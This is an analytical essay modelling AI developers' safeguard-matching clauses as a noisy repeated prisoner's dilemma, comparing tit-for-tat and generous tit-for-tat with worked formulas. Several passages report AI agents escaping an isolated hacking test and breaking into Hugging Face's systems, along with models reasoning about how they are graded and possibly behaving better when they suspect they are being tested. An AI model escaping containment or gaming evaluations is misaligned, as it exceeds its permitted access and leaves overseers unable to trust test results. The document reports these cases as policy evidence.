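# Forgiving reciprocity in AI developers' safeguard-matching clauses when signals are noisy

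## Safeguard-matching clauses as a repeated game

A safeguard-matching clause is a published rule that makes an AI developer's safeguards depend on those of its rivals. Safeguards are measures to keep a powerful model from causing serious harm, such as filters that block help with weapons, security against theft of the model, and monitoring of its behavior in training and use. They take time and money, so a developer that keeps them while its competitors do not may fall behind. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

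Developers cannot see one another's safeguards clearly. Outsiders can probe a competitor's filters, but they mostly cannot see its internal monitoring or unpublished tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the risk framework of the company that makes the Claude models, also contains commitments that depend on competitors, and it acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. A developer that promises to match safeguards it sees poorly will sometimes respond to a cut that never happened and sometimes miss a real one. How harshly it should respond to an apparent cut is close to a question that game theorists have studied for decades using the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

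### Keep and cut

The game has two players. The clause-holder is the developer that has the clause, and the rival is the developer whose conduct it responds to. In each round, both choose whether to *keep* their safeguards or *cut* (weaken) them, without knowing what the other will choose. Game theorists call these moves "cooperate" and "defect". Each of the four possible outcomes has a standard letter. The points in the table come from *The Evolution of Cooperation*, by the political scientist Axelrod (1984), and the last column gives a simpler version.

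| Own move | Other's move | Own payoff | Axelrod's points | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut | keep | T, the temptation | 5 | b |
| keep | keep | R, the reward | 3 | b − c |
| cut | cut | P, the punishment | 1 | 0 |
| keep | cut | S, the sucker's payoff | 0 | −c |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Theorists usually also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Only these relations matter, so the payoffs need not be equal for the two players, or even in the same units, as Axelrod points out. The model can therefore apply to a giant company and a start-up.

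In the simpler version, b is what one developer gains when the other keeps its safeguards, and c is what a developer gives up by keeping its own. The four payoffs are in the right order whenever b > c > 0. This version assumes that cutting safeguards saves the same amount, c, whatever the other developer does. In Axelrod's numbers, cutting gains 2 points against a developer that keeps its safeguards but only 1 against a developer that cuts them. The simplification seems acceptable for thinking about clauses, since nobody knows the real payoffs well enough to need four separate numbers.

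The components of c are easier to identify than those of b, and are mostly lost time and lost revenue. OpenAI put a figure on part of this in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring for the company's most capable training runs adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need, and that OpenAI also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for deployment. Neither number converts easily into dollars, but they give a sense of the scale.

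The benefit b has two parts. The first is competitive relief, since a rival that keeps its safeguards also bears the burden of them and so pulls ahead less quickly. OpenAI used this argument when it proposed shared safety standards in its November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the argument that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The second part of b is a lower risk of disaster. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy because overall catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so one company's precautions cannot reduce it to an acceptable level.

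A developer's own safeguards also lower the shared risk, and the developer benefits from some of that reduction. So c has to be the time and revenue the developer loses by keeping a safeguard, minus the value to it of the added safety. For some safeguards, c is probably negative. A company would keep those whatever its rivals did, so they need no matching clause. The dilemma concerns only the safeguards for which c is positive.

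A round corresponds roughly to one major model release. OpenAI publishes findings under its framework with each frontier release, so a release is a natural time for rivals to learn something new about its safeguards. This is only an approximation, because safeguards can lapse during training between releases, and companies release models at different times. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) lists a version of the game in which players take turns, which is closer to how the industry works, but most of the research uses the simultaneous version.

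### Why cutting wins one round

Suppose there is only one release. If the rival keeps its safeguards, a developer that cuts its own gets b instead of b − c. If the rival cuts, a developer that also cuts gets 0 instead of −c. Cutting is better by c in both cases, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore cut and get 0, although both would have got b − c by keeping their safeguards.

Repeating the game does not sustain cooperation if both players know how many rounds there will be. In the last round, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both cut safeguards. Their choices in the second-to-last round therefore cannot affect the last, so they cut safeguards there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod notes that this argument fails when the players do not know which round is the last. AI developers are mostly in that position, since nobody has announced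 a final model. But a company might come to believe that one coming release will permanently settle the race. It would then treat that release as the last round, and a promise of future matching would have little influence on it.

The continuation factor δ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one (Axelrod writes it as w). It lies between 0 and 1 because players care less about later payoffs and because there may be no next round. One point in every round, forever, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 points if δ is 0.9 and 2 if δ is 0.5. An AI developer's δ would fall if the developer were running out of money, or if it expected to be so far ahead by the next release that its rivals' safeguards no longer mattered to it.

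When δ is high, the immediate payoff from a developer's action can matter less than the action's effect on the other side's next move. The action has this effect only if the other side follows a rule that responds to it.

### Tit-for-tat

The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Under this rule, a developer with a safeguard-matching clause would keep its safeguards at the first release and, at each later release, do whatever its rival did at the previous one.

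Consider a rival that faces this rule and is tempted to cut just once. The cut saves it c now. In the next round the clause-holder cuts in reply, and the rival loses the benefit b, which it weighs at δb because it comes a round later. If the rival goes back to keeping at once, the clause-holder does too in the round after that, and the episode is over. So a single cut fails to pay as long as

δb ≥ c, or equivalently δ ≥ c/b.

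With b = 3 and c = 1, any δ of at least one third is enough. Cutting safeguards permanently is no better for the rival. It would collect b once and then nothing, whereas keeping them throughout is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ), which is at least as much when δ meets the same threshold. Axelrod shows more generally that nobody can do better against tit-for-tat than by playing tit-for-tat, provided δ is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, δ must be at least two thirds.

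This makes tit-for-tat a good reply to itself, but it doesn't make it the best rule. Axelrod proved that when δ is high enough, no rule is best regardless of what the other player does. A player should always defect against an opponent who always defects, but should never defect against one who cooperates until the first defection and then never cooperates again. Axelrod held a tournament to find out which rules do well against a mixture of opponents.

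### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod invited fourteen researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs to his first tournament, and he added a fifteenth program, RANDOM, which chose its moves by coin toss. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the rules and full scores. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, and the highest total score won. Two programs would score 600 points each if they always cooperated with each other, and 200 each if they always defected. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto entered the simplest program, tit-for-tat, which won with an average of 504. The runner-up averaged 500, and RANDOM came last with 276.

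Axelrod then circulated the results and invited new entries. He received 62, from six countries, and again added RANDOM. The length of each match was now determined by chance, so that nobody could plan to defect on the final move without being punished. Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again, even though the other entrants knew it had won the first time.

This is odd because tit-for-tat cannot outscore anyone it plays. It defects only after the other side has defected, so it never exploits its partner more often than its partner exploits it. In the first tournament it lost to the runner-up by 595 points to 600, a gap of one unanswered defection. Amnon Rapoport (not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat) and colleagues re-ranked the fifteen programs by matches won, and tit-for-tat came last with none. The program with the most wins, twelve, had finished eleventh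 on points.

Tit-for-tat won because Axelrod added up points across all the matches. It earned the full 600 points, or close to it, with every program that would cooperate, and it never ended a match more than one exploitation behind. The programs that beat their partners usually did so in matches where both scored badly. Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". A nice program is never the first to defect, and the eight nice programs took the first eight places.

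The tournament results are weaker evidence that tit-for-tat is the best rule than their fame suggests. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to replay it as a two-stage contest, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Over all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 percent of the contests and the original runner-up won 30 percent. When they matched only the eight nice programs against one another, tit-for-tat tied for last place. Its original victory owed a lot to which losing programs had entered. A safeguard clause relies instead on the condition δ ≥ c/b, which does not depend on the other entrants.

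If an AI developer cared only about being ahead of its rival, it would be equally well off whether both companies kept their safeguards or both cut them. R would equal P, and a clause would have nothing to protect. The model applies only to the extent that developers also want what mutual keeping brings, above all a lower chance of catastrophe.

### If keeping is the best reply to keeping

The prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic a model. Suppose that cutting safeguards while the rival keeps them brings a small lead and a noticeably higher risk of disaster, so that a developer would rather not do it. Then R is greater than T, while P is still greater than S, which makes this an assurance game. Each side's best reply is to match the other, so each will keep its safeguards if it is confident that the other will.

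Some of what Anthropic has written is consistent with an assurance game. It promises to match or exceed its competitors' level of risk reduction, delaying its own development if necessary, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparably capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It also warns that if one developer paused while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma who had settled on tit-for-tat could make the same promise, so the text does not show which game Anthropic thinks it is in.

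Leniency is riskier in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance game. In an assurance game, the rival gains nothing by cutting safeguards while the clause-holder keeps its own, so the clause-holder can overlook many apparent cuts without encouraging real ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival benefits from every cut the clause-holder overlooks. A clause lenient enough to be useful but strict enough to work in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore also work in an assurance game.

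### Forgiveness and deterrence

Axelrod called tit-for-tat forgiving because it punishes a defection only once. Grim trigger, by contrast, cooperates until the first defection and never again. Axelrod reports that it finished 52nd of the 62 entries in the second tournament, the worst of the 39 nice ones. For a safeguard clause, a stricter measure of forgiveness is more useful. The forgiveness rate g is the probability that a developer does not respond to a cut it observes in a rival's safeguards. Tit-for-tat does not forgive at all by this measure, so its g is 0. A developer that keeps its safeguards whatever its rivals do has a g of 1.

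A clause deters a rival from cutting safeguards if the rival, knowing the rule, does no better by cutting them than by keeping them. Tit-for-tat deters cutting whenever δ is at least c/b. Unconditional keeping never deters it, because the rival can then get b in every round by cutting, instead of b − c by keeping.

One advantage of a published clause is that rivals can read it in advance and adjust. The programs in the tournaments could not announce their rules, so opponents of grim trigger discovered its threat only after setting it off. But a company can change its rule partway through the game, which a program could not do during a match. Constantin reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework that contains its clause.

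Programs in Axelrod's tournaments had little reason to leave a defection unanswered, since every recorded defection had really happened and was intentional. Axelrod noted that his model leaves out problems in carrying out a choice and uncertainty about what the other player actually did. AI developers face both, and a clause with g = 0 will respond to every mistake as if it were a betrayal. Raising g makes the clause safer against mistakes but easier to exploit. The question is how high g can go before a developer gains by cutting its safeguards, and whether that limit leaves enough room for the errors developers will make about one another.

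## How slips and misreadings set off mutual safeguard cuts

If two AI developers both follow tit-for-tat and nothing goes wrong, both keep their safeguards indefinitely. Game theorists call the things that can go wrong *noise*, meaning any gap between what a player meant to do, what it did, and what others believe it did. The simplest case is a slip, where a developer means to keep its safeguards but fails to.

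### One slip, then another

*Include noise*, a page in the manual of the Axelrod software library for running prisoner's dilemma tournaments, gives a ten-round example with two tit-for-tat players and two errors. Here is that example with safeguards as the moves.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | keep | keep | keep | cut (slip) | keep | cut | keep | cut | cut | cut |
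| Clause-holder | keep | keep | keep | keep | cut | keep | cut | cut (slip) | cut | cut |

In round 4 the rival slips and cuts its safeguards. In round 5 the clause-holder copies that cut, while the rival copies the clause-holder's round 4 move and goes back to keeping its safeguards. In round 6 they swap places, because each copies what the other did in round 5. Without another error this would go on forever, with one developer cutting in every round, although neither wanted to start cutting.

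In round 8, the clause-holder cuts its safeguards by mistake when it should have copied the rival's keep from round 7. The rival also cuts in round 8, so both copy a cut in round 9 and in every round after that. If the only error in round 8 had been the rival keeping its safeguards when its rule called for a cut, both developers would have been keeping theirs again.

While the developers take turns cutting, each gets b in one round and −c in the next. That averages (b − c)/2 per round, half of what each would earn if both kept their safeguards. Once both cut, each gets nothing.

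A slip is more damaging if the two developers take turns, so that each sees the other's latest release before making its own. After a single slip by the rival, the clause-holder cuts safeguards at its next release, the rival responds with a cut of its own, and the mutual cutting continues unbroken. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) confirms that two tit-for-tat players who take turns cannot return to cooperation unless one of them makes another mistake.

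### Why cooperation falls to half

Over a long game the damage does not depend on how rare the errors are. Let ε be the probability that a developer does the opposite of what its rule requires in a given round. (*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* uses the same definition of an implementation error.) Let q be the probability that the rival kept its safeguards in the last round. The clause-holder keeps its own in this round if the rival kept and the clause-holder makes no error, or if the rival cut and the clause-holder does make one. The probability of this is

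(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(q − ½).

The right-hand side shows what happens over time. However far q is from one half, the next probability is closer to one half by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The same is true for the rival. Since both developers intend to keep their safeguards in round 1, the probability that either one does so in round n is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero at any error rate above zero, though more slowly when the rate is lower, so in the long run each developer keeps its safeguards only half the time.

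| Error rate per round | Chance of keeping in round 10 | In round 20 | In round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| 5% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 51% | 50% |

The developers keep their safeguards *at the same time* even less often. One error turns mutual keeping into alternating cuts. An error during alternation is equally likely to lead to mutual keeping or mutual cutting, and an error during mutual cutting leads back to alternation. Errors are equally likely in all of these conditions, so the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual keeping, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual cutting. The average payoff is (R + S + T + P)/4, the same as if both players chose every move by tossing a coin. With Axelrod's points this is 2.25 instead of 3, and in the simpler version of the payoffs it is (b − c)/2.

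Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels", and that some unconditional generosity can restore it without inviting exploitation. Axelrod's tournaments could not have revealed this weakness because they did not include noise.

This result describes the long run, and AI developers may not play many rounds. If errors affected 1 percent of major releases, two developers with tit-for-tat clauses would still have about a nine in ten chance of keeping their safeguards at the tenth release. At 5 percent, the chance would be two in three. So the collapse matters in practice if developers misjudge one another, or fail to do what they intended, at more than a few percent of releases, and the AI cases of the past two years suggest that they do.

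### Slips, misreadings and disputes

A misreading starts the same echo as a slip. If the clause-holder wrongly believes that its rival has cut safeguards, it cuts its own at the next release, the rival copies that cut, and the formula above applies unchanged. Disputes over what counts as a cut are a third source of trouble, which the standard models leave out. Both sides may know all the facts and still disagree about whether a developer broke its commitments.

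Slips, misreadings and disputes about definitions need different remedies. After a slip, the developer at fault can repair its safeguards and admit the failure. A developer whose safeguards were misread has nothing to repair, but better information helps, such as the findings of an outside audit. More information does little to settle a dispute about definitions, so developers need clearer wording or someone with the authority to decide.

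The best-known candidate for a slip occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the agents to do this. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release.

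But OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. The monitors that read models' reasoning in many other internal settings were not running either. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. An internal team had also noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance.

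California sued OpenAI over the incident on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

Both readings have some support. The escape looks like a slip, but it followed a deliberate decision to test without the usual safeguards. How a competitor should treat that decision depends partly on what other developers do in similar tests. If they also switch off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, OpenAI did not cut its safeguards relative to theirs. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training and made monitoring compulsory for more of its work, which also fits a slip. This is only moderate evidence, because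 public pressure would have pushed a company that had cut safeguards deliberately to respond in a similar way.

Misreadings are harder to document because someone has to discover the mistake. In March 2026, two outside researchers reported in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro with no published safety tests. The only system card, the developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards, covered a sister model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. After a reader objected, the researchers added a prominent correction. The Pro version was probably the same model with extra software that tries a task several times and picks the best result, and OpenAI had treated its Pro versions this way since at least o3-pro. A competitor that loosened its safeguards in response to the post would probably have been matching a cut that never happened.

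The researchers withdrew only some of their claims. They still argued that the combination of the model and the extra software should have its own tests because it is more capable than the model alone. The disagreement was now about whether the combination counts as a new model, rather than about an apparently missing safety test.

An official body's wording can also affect whether a matching clause seems to apply. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July 2026, whereas OpenAI describes the same model as an internal prototype. The attorney general may have used the word loosely, but OpenAI's own matching clause applies when a competitor *releases* a high-risk system. A company with the same clause might have found grounds to use it in the attorney general's account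 but not in OpenAI's.

GPT-4.1 is a clearer case of a dispute. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI released the model in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. People agreed that no report existed but disagreed about whether OpenAI owed one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, criticized the company's focus on "frontier" models because OpenAI and others had used technical definitions of the word as an excuse for not publishing safety evaluations of powerful models. OpenAI had added its matching clause to its framework that same week. The clause depends on terms such as "high-risk" and "comparable safeguards", which are at least as open to argument as "frontier".

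A similar disagreement followed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that high cybersecurity risk alone did not trigger the requirement, but it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard.

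Disputes are unlikely to cancel out over time, because a developer has an incentive to read an unclear rule generously when judging its own conduct and strictly when judging a competitor's. Each side can then sincerely believe that it has kept its safeguards and that the other cut first.

### Noise that hides real cuts

The one-half result assumes that errors are symmetric, so that a cut turns into a keep as often as the reverse. For slips this seems too optimistic. A company can easily fail to maintain a safeguard it wanted, but it will rarely maintain one by accident. Psychologists call this *negative noise*, which Klapwijk and Van Lange define in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* as the other side sometimes behaving less cooperatively than it intended.

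If all noise is negative, two tit-for-tat players eventually cooperate much less than half the time, because errors can end cooperation but never restore it. The probability that a developer keeps its safeguards in round n is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5 percent, this probability drops to 36 percent by round 20 and keeps falling towards zero. When errors are symmetric, it is 56 percent at round 20.

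Noise can also make a developer look better than it is. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a 2025 paper on reputation and cooperation, includes in its model an error in which observers mistake defection for cooperation, because defectors have an incentive to misrepresent what they did. An AI company that has weakened a safeguard has the same incentive, and much of the evidence about its safeguards comes from the company itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that at three of the nine developers it grades, the gap between public messages and conduct makes stated commitments an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

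The models themselves may hide weaknesses from outside testers. In the July incident, many of OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about how the test would be graded, and some kept up their attack because of what they believed about the grading. OpenAI calls this *metagaming*. A model that reasons this way may also suspect that it is being tested for safety and behave better than it would in ordinary use. A competitor relying on the results would then overestimate the developer's safeguards, even if no one intended to deceive anyone.

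Two numbers are enough to describe misreadings in both directions. The false-alarm rate f is the probability that an observer takes kept safeguards for a cut. The detection rate d is the probability that the observer recognizes a real cut, so 1 − d is the probability of missing one. If misreadings are the only errors, two tit-for-tat players end up keeping their safeguards in this share of rounds:

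(1 − d) / (1 − d + f).

When f and 1 − d are equal, the share is one half, as before. When observers catch every real cut but sometimes raise a false alarm, the share is zero. With f at 20 percent, raising d from 70 to 95 percent lowers the share from 60 to 20 percent.

Better detection makes cooperation worse because a missed cut works as accidental forgiveness. Once a false alarm has started an echo, the developers can return to mutual keeping only if one of them misses a cut and so does not copy it. Developers still have reason to detect cuts well, because a rival that knows its cuts will go unnoticed can exploit that, and because the rates of missed cuts and false alarms affect how much deliberate forgiveness a clause can safely allow. These effects suggest that developers who improve their monitoring of one another should reduce false alarms at the same time.

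### What safety reports suggest about error rates

Nobody has measured f or d for AI developers. The closest data are on safety reports, which are the main public evidence of what safeguards a company has. In the spring of 2025, several of these reports were late, thin or missing. Fortune (2025) found that by April 9 Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research weeks after releasing it, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. A late report creates a temporary false alarm if the company did the tests on time, because until the report appears, a competitor cannot tell that company from one that skipped them.

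Broader surveys have found gaps too large to treat as occasional lapses:

| Source | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) | 100 model cards | Technical categories appear in over 90%, safety-critical ones often in under half |
| Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) | 13 companies | 7 submitted a transparency report, and the researchers prepared the other 6 |
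| University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* | 30 AI agents, 13 of them highly autonomous | 4 of the 13 disclose any safety evaluations |

Outside audits do not yet fill these gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on these audits as inconsistent, even between models from the same developer, and system cards often mention the auditors without explaining what they did.

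These figures measure what companies publish, while a matching clause is about what companies do, so none of them should be read as an error rate. Anthropic, for example, was one of the six companies that did not submit a report to the Stanford researchers, yet it received the highest overall grade of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. A competitor that treated the missing report as a sign of weakened safeguards would have raised a false alarm.

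Slips are just as hard to count. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. Without the number of tests or any indication of how serious most of the incidents were, we can't turn this figure into a rate, but it does suggest that outsiders hear about only a small part of what goes wrong.

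Some apparent cuts are real. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, in some cases by making those promises depend on competitors. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies consistently weaken or abandon commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns on the issue, so it has reason to look for violations, but anyone can read the changes to the published promises.

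Even so, false alarms could outnumber real cuts. Suppose, for illustration, that developers cut safeguards at 10 percent of releases, and that competitors recognize 70 percent of those cuts and raise false alarms at 20 percent of the other releases. Out of 100 releases, competitors would correctly identify 7 cuts and wrongly report 18. A developer following tit-for-tat would respond to all 25, and nearly three quarters of its responses would be to cuts that never happened.

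## Forgiving a fixed share of cuts: generous tit-for-tat

The simplest way to stop an echo is to leave some apparent cuts unanswered. Generous tit-for-tat does this at random. A developer that followed it would proceed like this:

1. At the first release, keep safeguards.
2. At each later release, look at what the rival did at its previous one. If the rival kept its safeguards, keep.
3. If the rival cut, keep anyway with probability g. Otherwise cut.

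If g is one third, step 3 is like rolling a die and forgiving the cut on a one or a two. The developer does not count earlier cuts, so it is as likely to forgive the tenth as the first.

Forgiving cuts at random keeps the rival from predicting which ones will go unanswered. If the clause-holder instead overlooked exactly every third cut, then after two accidental cuts had drawn replies, the rival would know that it could make the next one deliberately without a reply. (Announced allowances, covered in a later section, carry this risk but are clearer.) A company would find it awkward to make decisions about its safeguards at random, but it could get much the same effect by answering every cut with a smaller one. If harms and benefits scale with the size of a cut, a reply two thirds as large as the original harms the rival as much, on average, as a full reply two times in three.

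### The highest safe forgiveness rate

If g is too large, a developer gains by cutting safeguards. The baseline limit on g assumes that both developers see each other's moves correctly, that neither makes a move by mistake, and that the next round counts as much as this one (δ = 1). Delay, missed cuts and false alarms all change this limit, as the next section shows.

Take a rival that cuts once and then goes back to keeping. It gains T − R in the round of the cut. In the next round the clause-holder replies with probability 1 − g, and the rival, which is keeping again, then gets S instead of R. The cut does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

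(1 − g)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or equivalently g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

A rival might also cut for good. It would then get T in the rounds when the clause-holder forgives and P in the others, an average of gT + (1 − g)P, where steady keeping would bring R. Permanent cutting does not pay if

g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The deterrence limit is the smaller of these two values. With Axelrod's points of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is 1 − 2/3, or one third, for occasional cuts and 2/4, or one half, for permanent cutting. So the clause-holder can forgive at most one cut in three. If it forgave 40 percent of cuts, a rival that cut permanently would average 2.6 points a round, less than the 3 it would get by always keeping its safeguards, but a rival that cut at every other release would average 3.1.

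Here, a developer is more tempted to cut occasionally than permanently, because cutting gains it more against a developer that keeps its safeguards (2 points) than against one that cuts them (1 point). When the second gain is larger, the temptation to cut permanently sets the limit on forgiveness. That could happen if a developer cut mainly to avoid being the only one keeping safeguards.

If a rival cannot gain from either of these two patterns of cuts, it cannot gain from a more complicated one. Generous tit-for-tat is a *reactive* rule, which means it depends only on the other side's last move. As Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi explain in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026), a player facing a reactive rule always has a best reply that depends only on the player's own last move. With two moves available, the rival therefore needs to consider only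 always keeping, always cutting and alternating between them. Alternating benefits the rival under the same condition as a single cut, so the two inequalities cover every case.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015) credit the formula to Molander in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Molander's paper on generosity was published in 1985, seven years before the simulation by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund that made the rule well known.

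In the simpler version of the payoffs, T − R is c, R − S and T − P are both b, and R − P is b − c. Both limits then become

g ≤ 1 − c/b,

which is how Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, define generous tit-for-tat. If keeping safeguards costs a third of what the other side's safeguards are worth, the clause-holder can forgive two cuts in three. If it costs four fifths, it can forgive only one in five. The safeguards that developers are most tempted to drop are therefore the ones for which a clause can afford the least forgiveness.

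### Why the limit is a poor target

At exactly g = 1 − c/b, the rival has no reason to cut, but it has no reason to keep either. Suppose it keeps in a share x of rounds. The clause-holder keeps after all of those and after a fraction g of the rest, so the rival's average payoff is

b[x + (1 − x)g] − cx = gb + x[(1 − g)b − c].

The last bracket is the rival's gain from each additional round of keeping. With b = 3 and c = 1, this gain is 2 under tit-for-tat, 1 when g is one third, and 0 when g is two thirds. At two thirds, the limit, every pattern of keeping and cutting earns the rival the same amount.

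Game theorists call a rule with this property an equalizer. Lesigang and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who copied more successful strategies, in a game with a third, moderately cooperative move. When the whole population used one equilibrium strategy and a newcomer arrived with a random one, the newcomer's strategy replaced equalizers more often than any other kind of equilibrium. A clause-holder that wants deterrence to survive a small mistake about b or c should stay somewhat below the limit.

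Real players also respond to the incentive less sharply than the formula implies. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman had 41 young West Germans play three 100-round games against a computer for small cash payments. The computer copied the player's last move with a fixed probability and otherwise did the opposite, so it sometimes punished cooperation and sometimes forgave defection. Given the payoffs, always cooperating was the best reply if the computer copied more than 11/16 of moves, and always defecting was best if it copied fewer.

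Players cooperated 48.5 percent of the time when the computer copied 7/8 of their moves, and 30.3 percent when it copied 5/8. Thirty-five of the 41 players cooperated more against the stricter program. Crossing the limit therefore changed behavior in the predicted direction, but by far less than the all-or-nothing switch expected of players who calculated perfectly. Hinting to players that the computer's moves might depend on theirs raised cooperation by 11 to 13 percentage points at both settings, even where cooperating lost them money. An AI company with lawyers and analysts would presumably calculate better than a teenage player, but it would know its payoffs much less precisely.

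### What forgiveness repairs

When both developers follow generous tit-for-tat, an echo ends the first time either of them forgives a cut. If each forgives a share g of cuts, a slip leads to an average of (1 − g)/g retaliatory cuts before the echo ends. That average is two at a forgiveness rate of one third, nine at 10 percent and 99 at 1 percent.

The long-run effect follows from a short calculation, with ε again as the slip rate. After a keep, the other developer keeps with probability 1 − ε. After a cut, it keeps if it forgives and does not slip, or if it means to reply and slips. The probability of that is

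q = g(1 − ε) + (1 − g)ε = g + ε − 2εg.

If each developer keeps in a share x of rounds over the long run, then x must equal (1 − ε)x + q(1 − x), which gives

x = q/(q + ε) = (g + ε − 2εg)/(g + 2ε − 2εg).

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves give a formula for any two reactive rules, and it reduces to this one when the rules are the same.

| Forgiveness rate g | Rounds kept, 1% slips | Rounds kept, 5% slips | Average replies after one slip |
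|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 50% | no end without another slip |
| 1% | 66% | 54% | 99 |
| 5% | 86% | 66% | 19 |
| 10% | 92% | 74% | 9 |
| 33⅓% | 97% | 88% | 2 |
| 100% (always keep) | 99% | 95% | 0 |

When slips are rare, most of the gain in kept rounds comes from the first few percentage points of forgiveness. At a slip rate of 1 percent, raising the forgiveness rate from zero to 10 percent increases the share of kept rounds by 42 percentage points. Raising it from 10 percent to one third adds fewer than 6. Deterrence also weakens only slightly at first. Under Axelrod's payoffs, a single cut gains the rival 2 points, and the expected punishment is 3 points under tit-for-tat, 2.7 at a forgiveness rate of 10 percent, and exactly 2 at one third.

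But the amount of forgiveness needed depends on the slip rate. A pair that forgives as often as it slips keeps about two thirds of the time, whether both rates are 1 percent or 5 percent. At a slip rate of 5 percent, a pair that forgives 10 percent of cuts still keeps only 74 percent of the time, and raising forgiveness to one third would improve that a good deal.

These figures are also long-run averages. At the tenth release, with 1 percent slips, each developer has a 94 percent chance of keeping its safeguards if both forgive a tenth of cuts and a 97 percent chance if they forgive a third, compared with 91 percent under tit-for-tat. With 5 percent slips, the chances are 77 and 88 percent, compared with 67. Low forgiveness rates look good in the long-run column because slips are so rare that even long echoes take up a small share of releases. But for two companies caught in an echo, nine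 replies at one major release each would take years. This is a reason to forgive more often than the 1 percent column alone would suggest, if the deterrence limit allows it.

### Nowak and Sigmund's simulation

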